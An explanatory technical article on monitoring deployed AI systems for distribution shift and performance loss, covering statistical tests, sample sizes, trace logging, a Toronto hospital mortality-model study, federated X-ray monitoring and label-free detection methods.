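# Monitoring deployed AI systems: detecting distribution shift, recording traces and correcting performance

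## What monitoring a deployed AI system involves

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how well it works once it is in use, so that someone can step in when performance falls below an agreed limit. Hospitals monitor models that estimate a patient's risk, software companies monitor chatbots and coding assistants, and operators of driverless cars monitor their fleets. The statistical methods come largely from factory quality control, where engineers had to tell whether differences between parts came from a faulty machine or from ordinary variation. Record-keeping comes from software engineering, where programmers use logs to work out what a program did.

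### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Developers commonly test an AI system before they release it. The results hold for the cases they collected and the conditions they set up, but both can differ once the system is in use, so performance can drop even if the model is unchanged. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, cite a model that identified emergency patients at high risk of hospital admission. Its inputs included breathing rate and how the patient had arrived. COVID-19 changed both, and the model's performance dropped.

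More testing before deployment helps only to a limited extent. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, points out that no set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet. Systems that generate text are harder still to test because the same request can produce different answers. They also depend on servers, search tools and other software that may change after testing.

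*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-4) defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, of a system that is at least partly in operation. This includes tracking, evaluation and data collection. The definition covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, but excludes social indicators and economic trends.

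The NIST team began with 23 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside specialists, and one with 157 attendees. (The document gives the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) The team then expanded its reading list to 87 papers using suggestions from the workshops and the papers' references. Reviewers sorted the statements and excerpts into six kinds of monitoring. Performance belongs mainly to what NIST calls functionality monitoring, which covers whether a system continues to work as intended. The team worked from notes rather than recordings, and its findings describe what practitioners find difficult, not how often deployed systems fail.

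It is also unclear how many systems are monitored at all. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### How the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build or test a system and the data that the system now meets. Let x stand for the inputs and y for the correct answer, which practitioners call the label. The probability of each combination of input and answer then splits into two factors:

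P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x)

P(x) describes which cases come in, and P(y|x) describes how likely each answer is for a given input. Their product, the joint distribution P(x, y), also equals P(y)P(x|y), where P(y) describes how common each answer is and P(x|y) describes what the cases with that answer look like.

A deliberately crude example model has one input, whether a patient has a fever, and predicts flu for everyone who does. Of 1,000 patients in the reference period, 200 have a fever, 200 have flu and 160 have both. The model is right about those 160 and about the 760 who have neither, so its accuracy is 92%. The table shows the model under three changes.

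| Per 1,000 patients | With fever | With flu | Flu among feverish | Flu among the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 200 | 200 | 80% | 5% | 92% |
| Covariate shift | 400 | 350 | 80% | 5% | 89% |
| Label shift | 350 | 400 | 91% | 12% | 89% |
| Concept drift | 200 | 140 | 50% | 5% | 86% |

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a nearby clinic starts sending its feverish patients to the hospital, which doubles the number of feverish patients there. A feverish patient is as likely to have flu as before, but the model's accuracy drops because it makes more mistakes on feverish patients than on others.

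In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. For example, when flu season arrives, the number of flu cases doubles, but 80% of people with flu still run a fever, as do 5% of people without it. Fever is now a stronger sign of flu, so a model that reported probabilities would understate the risk.

In concept drift, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. Suppose another virus replaces some of the flu cases, so that only half of the feverish patients now have flu. The number of fevers stays the same, so a monitor that counts fevers detects no change, even though accuracy has fallen by six points.

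A shift can also be harmless. If only 100 patients in 1,000 had a fever and P(y|x) stayed the same, accuracy would rise to 93.5%. A shift is harmful if it pushes performance below an agreed limit, and most of the difficulty in monitoring is telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

Real changes seldom fit these categories neatly. Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) note in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* that published definitions of shift often conflict. Dolin and colleagues note that standard tests cannot examine P(y|x) directly. They propose testing for label shift first and, if there is none, testing inputs and labels together for concept drift. If label shift and concept drift occur together, separating them requires additional methods.

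### The monitoring loop

The loop starts with a reference window, the earlier data that a team accepts as normal, such as the original test set or the first three months of use. If the window covers only summer, every flu season looks like a fault. Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the known seasonal pattern, subtracting it and monitoring what remains.

The current window holds the recent cases being compared, perhaps last week's or the last 1,000. A running average of all cases since deployment is a poor substitute because it responds too little to recent changes. After 100,000 cases at 90% accuracy, 1,000 cases at 80% lower the running average by only about 0.1 percentage points.

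The next step is to choose a statistic, a single number that measures the difference between the two windows. It can be the change in accuracy if labels are available; otherwise it has to compare inputs or outputs, as researchers did with data from seven Toronto hospitals. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of one variable in the two windows. A two-sample test then gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the data in both windows came from the same distribution.

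The threshold is the value at which the monitor raises an alarm. Setting it by statistical significance alone works badly. For example, Shankar and Parameswaran trained a model on New York taxi rides from January 2020 to predict whether a rider would tip more than 20% of the fare, then compared week-long windows from February onwards with the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found a significant difference throughout, but accuracy began to fall only in late March. With that many rides, the test detects differences far too small to matter.

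Dolin and colleagues therefore build the limit into the test. Their monitor can check whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerated amount since release, or whether it is now below a fixed minimum. The two checks can give different results. A model whose accuracy fell from 95% to 91% has exceeded a tolerated drop of three points but is still above a minimum of 90%. Either limit can serve as an acceptable bound, which is a performance limit set in advance that someone must act on if it is crossed. Such bounds can have legal force for medical devices.

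An alarm does not identify the cause of a problem, and diagnosis can take longer than detection. Shankar and Parameswaran describe a company whose mobile app relied on about 20 prediction tasks, each with some 10,000 input features. After accuracy dropped in one of the models, a scan of the features for missing and outdated values led to the job that refreshed user information. The job had not run successfully for weeks, so the models had kept using old values and did badly on people who had just signed up.

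The correction depends on that diagnosis. Retraining on recent data suits a slow change in the world. At the app company it would have built the fault into the model, and the engineers needed to repair the job instead. A hospital may also suspend a model while it investigates. If the old reference window no longer describes normal operation afterwards, the team has to choose a new one.

Some monitoring checks can run more often than others. *State of the AI* describes a radiology team that checks daily for technical failures, with automatic e-mails to IT staff, and weekly for data drift and slower trends.

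### False alarms, power and delay

A monitor's false alarm rate is how often it signals a change when none has occurred. Its power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size, and its detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the change and the alarm.

In *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, Gan (2025) explains that researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false positive and aim for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect. Those figures apply to a single test, but a monitor tests repeatedly. If a system has not changed, 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level will produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, with a 93% chance of at least one. A stricter threshold reduces the number of false alarms but, for the same number of cases, also lowers power. Some methods instead control the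 error over the whole period. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) gives a monitor that, with enough data, keeps the probability of any false alarm across the full schedule of checks at or below a chosen level.

A long window averages out chance variation, which makes smaller changes easier to detect. However, it takes longer to fill, and just after a change it still consists mostly of old cases that dilute the effect. For an abrupt change, *Deciding When to Decide* bounds the delay at w + s − 2 cases, where w is the window length and s is the number of cases between checks. This bound holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the data used in each check grow. For a window of 1,000 cases and a check every 200, the bound is 1,198 cases, or about twelve days at 100 cases a day.

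In experiments, the effect of window length depended on the detector and the type of shift. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), longer windows generally raised the detection rate, but one detector did well at the shortest length while another needed many more images. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found short windows better for abrupt changes and long ones better for gradual changes. For classifiers that screen for unsafe content, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that changing the window length cut the average delay from 45.6 to 39.7 steps but caused slightly more false alarms. The false alarm rate ranged from 2% to 10% depending on the classifier, so a setting that suits one model may not suit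 another.

### How many cases a comparison needs

When the statistic is a success rate, simple arithmetic gives the window length. To detect a difference between two rates with 80% power at the 5% level, each window needs about

n = 7.84(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂)/d²

labelled cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, q is 1 − p, and d is the difference between the rates. The reasoning is short. A single yes-or-no result has variance pq, so the difference between two observed rates has a standard error of √((p₁q₁ + p₂q₂)/n). The true difference must be 1.96 standard errors to reach the two-sided 5% cut-off, and another 0.84 to pass it four times in five. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula, with 2.8² = 7.84.

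*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which comparing 50% with 65% requires 167 cases per group. Monitoring usually involves higher success rates and smaller differences. The last column below assumes that a team can label 100 cases a day.

| Success rate before and after | Cases per window | Days to fill the current window |
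|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 196 | 2 |
| 90% to 85% | 683 | 7 |
| 90% to 88% | about 3,800 | 38 |
| 90% to 89% | about 14,700 | 147 |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | about 23,500 | 235 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. The bottom row shows a problem for safety, because the failure rate has doubled from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 and it takes most of a year of monitoring to establish the increase.

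An overall average can also hide a drop that affects only some users. Suppose success falls from 90% to 80% for 5% of users and stays the same for everyone else. The overall rate drops by half a point, and detecting that takes about 57,700 cases per window. A monitor that tracks those users separately needs 196 of their cases, which arrive within some 3,900 cases overall. However, a team must either think of the right subset, called a slice, beforehand or test many slices, and each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

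The formula assumes independent cases, but patients on one ward or requests from one customer tend to resemble each other. To correct for this, Naqvi and colleagues multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. With groups of 20 and a correlation of only 0.05, the required n almost doubles. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that independence also fails when two versions of a model answer the same test questions, so that comparison needs a different calculation. The approximation is also unreliable for very rare failures, and Gan sets the minimum at five expected successes and five expected failures per group.

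### What a trace must contain

A success rate can show that performance fell, but not how a particular failure happened. To find that out, engineers use a trace, which is a time-ordered record of a single run, with its inputs, versions, intermediate steps, tool calls, outputs and result. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes such records, which link each action to its cause, from aggregate metrics such as error rates and response times. If the error rate of a customer-service agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps) rose from 2% to 4%, traces could show whether the model had misread the requests or a database had returned empty results.

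Most tracing tools divide a run into nested spans, one for each step. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), each span has an identifier, a kind (such as a model call or tool call), a status, a start time, a duration, and usually the input and output. A typical run in that paper has tens to a few hundred spans.

To reconstruct the run, an engineer also needs everything the model received at each step. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a logging system that stores the standing instructions, the complete text assembled before each model call, the request as sent, the definition of every tool, each use of the agent's memory and all changes to files. It records both the model name requested and the one the provider reports, because a provider can change the model behind a name. Without both names, an engineer can mistake a change of model for a change in the users.

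*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds the identity of the environment in which each tool ran and the version of the record format. The record should also distinguish evidence that someone deliberately withheld from evidence that the system never captured. The archive should include runs that ended in a timeout or garbled output, with the reason each was excluded. Evaluation software often drops these runs, and a success rate calculated from the rest will be too high.

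An engineer can use such a record to replay a decision by running the model again on the same stored inputs. If the engineer instead asks the model why it acted as it did, the answer is an explanation made up after the event. A language model may produce a different output when the decision is replayed, so the trace must also include the original output.

Full traces are expensive to store. Shankar recalls a start-up that had to purge its logs every few months, and she and Parameswaran suggest keeping random samples and summaries instead. This works for estimating averages, but a small random sample will mostly miss rare failures. Traces may also contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, an obstacle Rao and colleagues found in the literature.

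### The obstacles that practitioners report

Missing labels come first among the practical difficulties in the NIST document. Correct answers often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive, and much generated text has no reliable reference answer to compare it with. The case counts above are all for labelled cases, so a team without labels cannot make the comparison in the table, however many users it has.

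Baselines and thresholds are unsettled too. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline and how large a deviation from it should trigger a review. NIST classifies this as a gap, meaning an issue that has received too little attention, rather than a barrier, meaning a known obstacle. It also lists the lack of systematic ways to compare models as a gap.

Drift detection is a barrier. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?", and another asked what happens to drift monitoring when corrections quickly follow alarms. Each correction changes the system, and with it the data used in the next comparison.

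Some performance losses appear only over months. Tracking them is a separate barrier because the team has to log more, observe the system for longer and keep its measurements comparable throughout.

The document lists scattered logs under operational monitoring, which covers infrastructure, but they hamper work on performance just as much. When a request passes through several services, each may hold only part of the trace, and delays between services make it impossible to record the state of every part of the system at the same instant.

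## Seven Toronto hospitals: detecting shift before outcomes are known

A model that predicts deaths is hard to monitor by counting its mistakes. Nobody can check a two-week prediction until the patient has died or the two weeks are over, and because most patients survive, it takes many cases to measure how well the model identifies those who die. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues therefore built a monitor that works without outcomes, described in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025). They used the records of 143,049 adults who stayed at least a day on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto-area hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020.

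The deployment was a simulation, done in 2022. The researchers trained and validated the model on records from 2010 to 2018 and treated records from 2019 and 2020 as future data. No doctor acted on the predictions, so the study cannot show whether the monitor would have improved care.

The model estimated the probability that a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, first 24 hours after admission and then every 24 hours. Its 91 inputs covered laboratory tests, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative details, averaged by day over six days. Adding diagnosis codes improved overall results but widened the gaps between groups of patients, so the researchers left the codes out.

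The researchers measured performance mainly by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), falls when many of the patients with high scores survive. On the test records, AUROC was 0.87 for infectious diseases and 0.86 for circulatory diseases, but 0.77 for tumours and 0.75 for a group of mainly palliative care patients.

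### Comparing output scores instead of records

A patient's record holds up to 546 numbers (91 inputs on each of six days), and two-sample tests lose power quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Subasri and colleagues therefore compared the model's output scores instead. They took this step from black box shift estimation, which Lipton, Wang and Smola developed in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). The method works with any model whose outputs are available, even if its internal workings are not.

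Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained on data from a year in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, it suddenly predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. Since the model is the same, the patient population must have changed. The true rate may not be 5%, because the model makes mistakes. But if label shift is the only change, the model's error rates among patients with and without pneumonia are the same as before, and we can use them to calculate the true rate with simple arithmetic.

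The flu model in the earlier example flags 80% of people with flu and 5% of people without it. If s is the share of patients with flu, the model flags a share of 0.80s + 0.05(1 − s). In the reference period it flagged 200 patients in 1,000, which gives s = 20%. If it later flags 350 in 1,000, s is 40%, the figure in the label-shift row of the earlier table, and nobody has had to test a single patient for flu. With more than two possible answers, there is one such equation for each output:

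q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y)

Here ŷ is the model's output, y is the correct answer, p refers to the reference data and q to the current data, and the sum runs over all answers. The equations have a single solution if the confusion matrix, the table of how often the model gives each output for each correct answer, is invertible. For a model with two answers, the matrix is invertible if the model flags sick people at a different rate from healthy people, so even an inaccurate model can meet this condition. The reference data must also contain examples of every answer.

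Lipton and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the distribution of outputs stays the same if and only if the distribution of labels does. The proof doesn't apply to other kinds of shift. In the concept-drift example, the flu model flags 200 patients in 1,000 both before and after the change, so the formula still gives a flu rate of 20% when the true rate has fallen to 14%. In the covariate-shift example, the model flags 400, and the formula gives 47% when the true rate is 35%.

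Subasri and colleagues used the scores only to test whether two sets of patients came from the same distribution. They counted any significant difference as a shift, whatever its type.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Their test statistic was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how alike the cases are within each set with how alike they are across the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, a reference patient should resemble a current patient about as closely as another reference patient. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, give this estimate:

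MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

The x are the m reference scores and the x′ are the n current scores. The first two sums leave out comparisons of a case with itself. The kernel k measures similarity. For single scores a and b, it equals exp(−(a − b)²/σ), which is 1 when the scores are identical and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the combined data.

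Suppose two reference patients have scores of 0.1 and 0.3, and two current patients have scores of 0.7 and 0.9. The median of the six distances between them is 0.5, so σ = 0.5. The distance within each pair is 0.2, which gives a similarity of 0.92. The four distances across the pairs are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, with similarities of 0.73, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.28, or 0.49 on average. The result is

MMD² = 0.92 + 0.92 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.86

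A permutation test can then check whether 0.86 is unusually high. It shuffles the patients between the two sets, recalculates MMD² each time and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original. Four patients can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the two splits besides the original give −0.45 and −0.41 (the estimate can be negative). The p-value is therefore 1/3, which is the lowest possible with four patients split this way, however far apart their scores are.

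MMD can detect changes that don't affect the average. If every patient had a score of 0.5, and later half had 0.1 and half had 0.9, the average would stay the same but MMD would rise.

Subasri and colleagues chose this detector by trying several ways of compressing the data, with several tests, on records they had altered by either adding random noise or swapping features. Output scores combined with MMD worked best. Rabanser and colleagues had made a similar comparison on images of handwritten digits and small photographs, where output scores worked better with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With 1,000 images, that combination detected 70% of the shifts, compared with 50% for output scores with MMD. The best test evidently depends on the data, and random noise may not resemble the changes that occur in a hospital.

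### Differences between patients and hospitals

For each scenario, the researchers trained a model on one group of patients and compared its risk scores for held-out patients from that group with its scores for another group. They found no significant shift by sex. Among patients under 65, the shift was larger for younger age groups. Patients from nursing homes and from other acute care institutions also differed from the rest. These results confirm that the detector responds to real differences between patients, but a working model should produce a different spread of risk scores for a younger group.

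Models trained at the five academic hospitals transferred to the two community hospitals, but models trained at the community hospitals did not transfer to the academic ones. When the community-trained models were used at academic hospitals, AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07 but AUPRC fell by 0.26, so whether performance worsened for them depends on the measure. The researchers suggest that the community hospitals' higher share of nursing-home admissions and their suburban locations may explain the difference.

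### Three laboratory tests

In February 2015, two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle. The monitor detected no shift. At another hospital, the number of tests for BNP (a marker of heart failure) and for D-dimer (a marker of blood clots) changed, and the monitor detected a shift in both cases. The article gives conflicting years for these two changes.

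Performance also changed in several diagnostic groups. The article links the loss for respiratory diseases to both changes. In that group, AUROC fell by 0.12 and AUPRC by 0.26. The table gives the losses that Subasri and colleagues attribute to one test or the other.

| Test whose use changed | Diagnostic group | Change in AUROC | Change in AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNP | Mental and neurodevelopmental disorders | −0.23 | −0.19 |
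| BNP | Nervous system diseases | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| D-dimer | Tumours | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| D-dimer | Circulatory diseases | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| D-dimer | Digestive diseases | −0.16 | −0.21 |

An AUROC loss of 0.26 would make a good model nearly useless for those patients. However, the groups may be too small to support such exact figures. The D-dimer comparison had one tumour patient in the current data for every 30 in the reference data. The researchers also calculated their margins of error by training the model five times from different random starting points, so the margins don't include chance variation in which patients were admitted.

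It is also unclear why BNP testing would matter most for neurological and mental disorders. Doctors order a test for a reason, so if they start ordering it more or less often, a result, or the lack of one, may indicate something different about a patient. The study did not test this explanation.

### The 14-day window and COVID-19

The researchers tracked changes over time with a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time. They chose 14 days partly because the average stay was just under two weeks. Consecutive windows share 13 of their 14 days, so if admissions are steady, data from after an abrupt change make up only 7% of the window after one day and half of it after a week.

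The simulation ran from March 2019 to August 2020, about 550 days. If nothing had changed in that time, daily tests at the 5% level would have raised about 27 false alarms on average, and daily tests at the 1% level between five and six. These false alarms would tend to fall on consecutive days because the windows overlap. The 1% level worked better for triggering updates.

The researchers detected no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 period with the earlier records. The rolling window did show one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. The whole-period comparison probably missed it because calmer months diluted a few unusual weeks.

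### What the output scores can hide

Many different records lead to the same score, so the inputs can change while the distribution of scores stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this, but suspect that such cases are very unlikely unless someone deliberately causes them.

In hospitals, MMD can miss changes that affect the model's performance. Suppose the wards admit fewer heart patients and more cancer patients, and the new patients happen to have the same distribution of risk scores. MMD stays near zero, even though the model's AUROC is 0.86 for heart patients and 0.77 for cancer patients. As in the flu example, MMD would also miss concept drift, such as a new treatment halving the death rate among patients with the same test results.

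The troponin result therefore has more than one possible explanation. The new test may have made no difference to the predictions, or its effects on different patients may have cancelled out in the scores. The shift may also have been too small to detect. In the image experiments, when a change affected only 10% of the images, the best method detected it 54% of the time with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. Checking the troponin values separately would at least show whether the inputs had changed.

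One advantage of compression is that changes in inputs the model ignores do not set off an alarm, but other harmless shifts still can. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and gave it pictures from the other side. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

For cases like this, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell old data from new, then having an expert label the cases it most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. The approach suits X-rays, which a radiologist can read the same day. It helps much less with predictions of death, because an expert can't label an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

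### Retraining when the data shift

Subasri and colleagues also tested what to do after an alarm. They compared three ways of updating the model between March 2019 and August 2020:

- periodic updating, at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days
- updating after a detected shift, on the most recent 7 to 270 days of data
- updating after a detected shift, on all the data so far

Updates triggered by a shift did better than updates at fixed intervals. The article reports the best results with an update every 120 days on data from the previous 60 days, a 1% threshold and 1,000 hospital stays per test. The fixed schedules all had shorter intervals, so the advantage may come partly from updating less often. Training for longer at each update made the model overfit the new data and lose what it had learned from the old data, known as catastrophic forgetting. Using data from all patients also worked better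 than using data only from those for whom the model had been right.

The article gives a figure for only one of these gains, and that figure is hard to believe. During the pandemic, the updated model's AUROC was reportedly 0.44 higher than that of a locked model, which the researchers never updated. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the diagnostic groups that the article lists, on test records that included the pandemic. Either the locked model failed almost completely and the comparison of the whole COVID-19 period did not detect it, or the true gain is far smaller than 0.44.

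Tuning probably inflates the measured gain as well. The researchers tried different amounts of data, thresholds, sample sizes and lengths of training, and the article describes no separate period for making these choices, so the best settings seem to have been chosen on the same 18 months used to measure the gain. Suppose ten settings are equally good, but chance spreads their measured AUROCs with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will look about 0.03 better than it is. In a stricter test, the researchers would choose the settings using records from 2017 and 2018, then evaluate them once on the later records.

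The detection results also benefit from hindsight. In 2022 the researchers already knew about the pandemic and the laboratory changes, and they chose which periods to examine accordingly. Their results show that the monitor can respond to such events, but not how many unknown ones it would catch. Subasri and colleagues say that other hospitals would have to retune the settings and that the method needs testing on live data.

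Unlike detecting shift, retraining requires known outcomes. For an alarm in mid-April 2020, the latest predictions with complete two-week outcomes would be from the start of that month, or earlier given delays in reporting. An update would therefore have relied partly on patient data from before the first wave.

The researchers also tried to correct for differences between hospitals by changing which hospitals' data they trained on. Training on all seven raised AUROC by 0.04 for both academic and community hospitals. Community hospitals gained slightly more, 0.05, from a model trained only on community hospitals. Performance at the academic hospitals got steadily worse as the researchers added community data in fine-tuning. One hospital did best with a model trained without another hospital's data. The two differed by 17% in the share of patients in the mainly palliative group, for whom the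 model worked worst.

### Monitoring across hospitals without pooling records

The Toronto researchers could draw on a shared research database, but hospitals that monitor a live system may not be allowed to send patient records elsewhere. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried a federated design in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, in which each hospital processes its own data and shares only totals and other summaries that identify no one. The first and last authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

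In the study, researchers ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on 898 past X-rays at one National Health Service trust in England or Scotland and 564 at another. Results reached the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image entered the system. This too was a simulation. The researchers had selected the X-rays to cover categories such as age, sex and season, so the images did not match a hospital's normal daily flow.

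Unlike the Toronto monitor, FAMOS checks inputs and outputs separately. For inputs, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the software measures how far each list is from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first site, most of which had real problems such as poor positioning. The count isn't evidence of drift, because FAMOS sets its threshold just above the 90th percentile of the same images, so it always flags a little under 10% of them.

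For outputs, FAMOS uses a cumulative sum chart, which adds up evidence case by case instead of comparing windows. The software uses a patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the tool is to report a given finding, then tests whether the odds have doubled or halved. If the expected probability is 10%, doubling the odds would raise it to 18.2%. Each case with the finding then adds 0.60, the natural logarithm of 18.2/10, to the running total, and each case without it subtracts 0.10. The software raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit.

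The charts gave three signals for one tool and one for the other. Luis and colleagues set each limit to allow about a 5% chance of a false alarm, but did not correct for the number of charts. A tool that reports 20 findings has 40 charts, one per finding in each direction, and those charts would give two false signals on average. Neither vendor updated its software during the study, so the researchers could not check whether the charts would detect a known change in a tool.

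FAMOS also tracks how often staff accept the tool's findings. Four readers at each site reviewed 18 cases in each of ten sessions. Agreement with the tool stayed at about 72% at the first site but rose from roughly 70% to 83% at the second, according to the fitted model. Without confirmed diagnoses, the researchers could not tell whether these readers had learned when to trust the tool or had begun to rely on it too much.

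A design like this could run the Toronto test at each hospital and share only the MMD values and alarms. Each hospital would need its own reference window, because a normal month at a community hospital can look like a shift at an academic one. Monitoring each hospital separately would also keep a local change, such as the drop in BNP testing at one hospital, from being averaged out across the region.

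Storage caused more difficulty than computation because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers tried to extract the second site's data after that period had ended, so they could report input and output monitoring for only one of the two sites. A 30-day limit on patient records would also have prevented the Toronto updates, which used 60 days of past data.

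## Alarms meant to sound only when performance falls

The Toronto monitor raised an alarm at any significant change in the scores, whether or not the predictions had got worse. Many changes do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Motion blur and a zigzag drawn across the digit are obvious to the eye, but neither consistently raised the error rate past the limit of ten percentage points above normal. Moving the digit to one side consistently pushed the error rate past that limit, though a person would hardly notice the change.

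A sensitive two-sample test on the images would flag all three distortions. An operator would prefer an alarm only for the third, but whether performance has fallen depends on the correct answers, and a monitor often has only the inputs.

### Why inputs alone cannot reveal accuracy

Suppose two hospitals use the flu model from the earlier example and see the same number of fevers. The first matches the reference period, and the model is 92% accurate there. The second matches the concept-drift case, in which another virus causes half of the fevers and the model is 86% accurate.

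A monitor without labels receives fever data and predictions that have the same distribution at both hospitals. Anything it calculates from them also has the same distribution at both, so it raises an alarm equally often. If it detects the problem at the second hospital 80% of the time, it also raises a false alarm at the first 80% of the time. Data from more patients doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a fever rate that is the same at both hospitals.

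*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a simulation of this case. When only the relation between input and answer changed, every label-free measure stayed exactly the same in every window. This result follows from the argument above, so the simulation mainly confirms that the software worked as intended.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version. Suppose we know the exact distribution of the old inputs and labels, and of the new inputs. We can then determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if our assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(y|x) for that data. It follows that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift.

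For example, suppose the number of feverish patients doubles to 400 in 1,000. Three explanations fit the inputs equally well.

| Explanation | With flu, per 1,000 | Flu among feverish | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 350 | 80% | 89% |
| Label shift | 467 | 93% | 88% |
| More fevers, half of them from another virus | 230 | 50% | 77% |

If we assume covariate shift, we can estimate accuracy by giving more weight to old labelled cases of the kinds that have become more common, provided the old data contain every kind of case that now comes in. If we assume label shift, we give more weight to old cases whose labels have become more common. Neither method gives an accuracy of 77%.

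Garg and colleagues' own method finds the confidence threshold at which the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If accuracy was 90%, 90% of the old cases lie above the threshold. If only 84% of new cases do, the method estimates that accuracy has fallen to 84%. Across a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the same threshold still works after the shift, which is false at the second hospital, where the model is as confident as before.

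### Disagreement among plausible models

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for disagreement between models instead. Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on similar cases but may give different answers on unfamiliar ones. Since those answers can't all be right, the deployed model may be wrong.

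Their method, disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring (D3M), has three steps:

1. The developers train a neural network whose last layer gives a range of possible scores for each case. The average over this range supplies the prediction that users receive.
2. They take a set of held-out cases, say 50, and draw 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the network's range of scores. For each set, they calculate how often its answers differ from the deployed model's, and they record the highest rate. Repeating this with 1,000 samples of held-out cases shows how high the maximum goes when nothing has changed.
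3. Once the model is in use, they do the same with 50 new cases. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest rate falls in the top 10% of the earlier maxima.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 earlier maxima were below 24%. The monitor then raises an alarm if any alternative set differs from the deployed model on at least 12 of the 50 new cases. The monitor needs no labels, and the hospital doesn't have to keep the training data.

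The software draws the answer for each case separately, so the 5,000 alternatives are not coherent models. In practice, the highest rate largely measures how unsure the network is about the cases. The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version that searches all models of a given type that have a low error rate on the original data.

For that version, with two possible answers, Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a shift does not increase disagreement, the false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level, provided there was enough training data. They also prove that if the maximum disagreement is higher on the new data than on the old, the monitor detects the shift with high probability given enough cases, and that larger increases require fewer cases.

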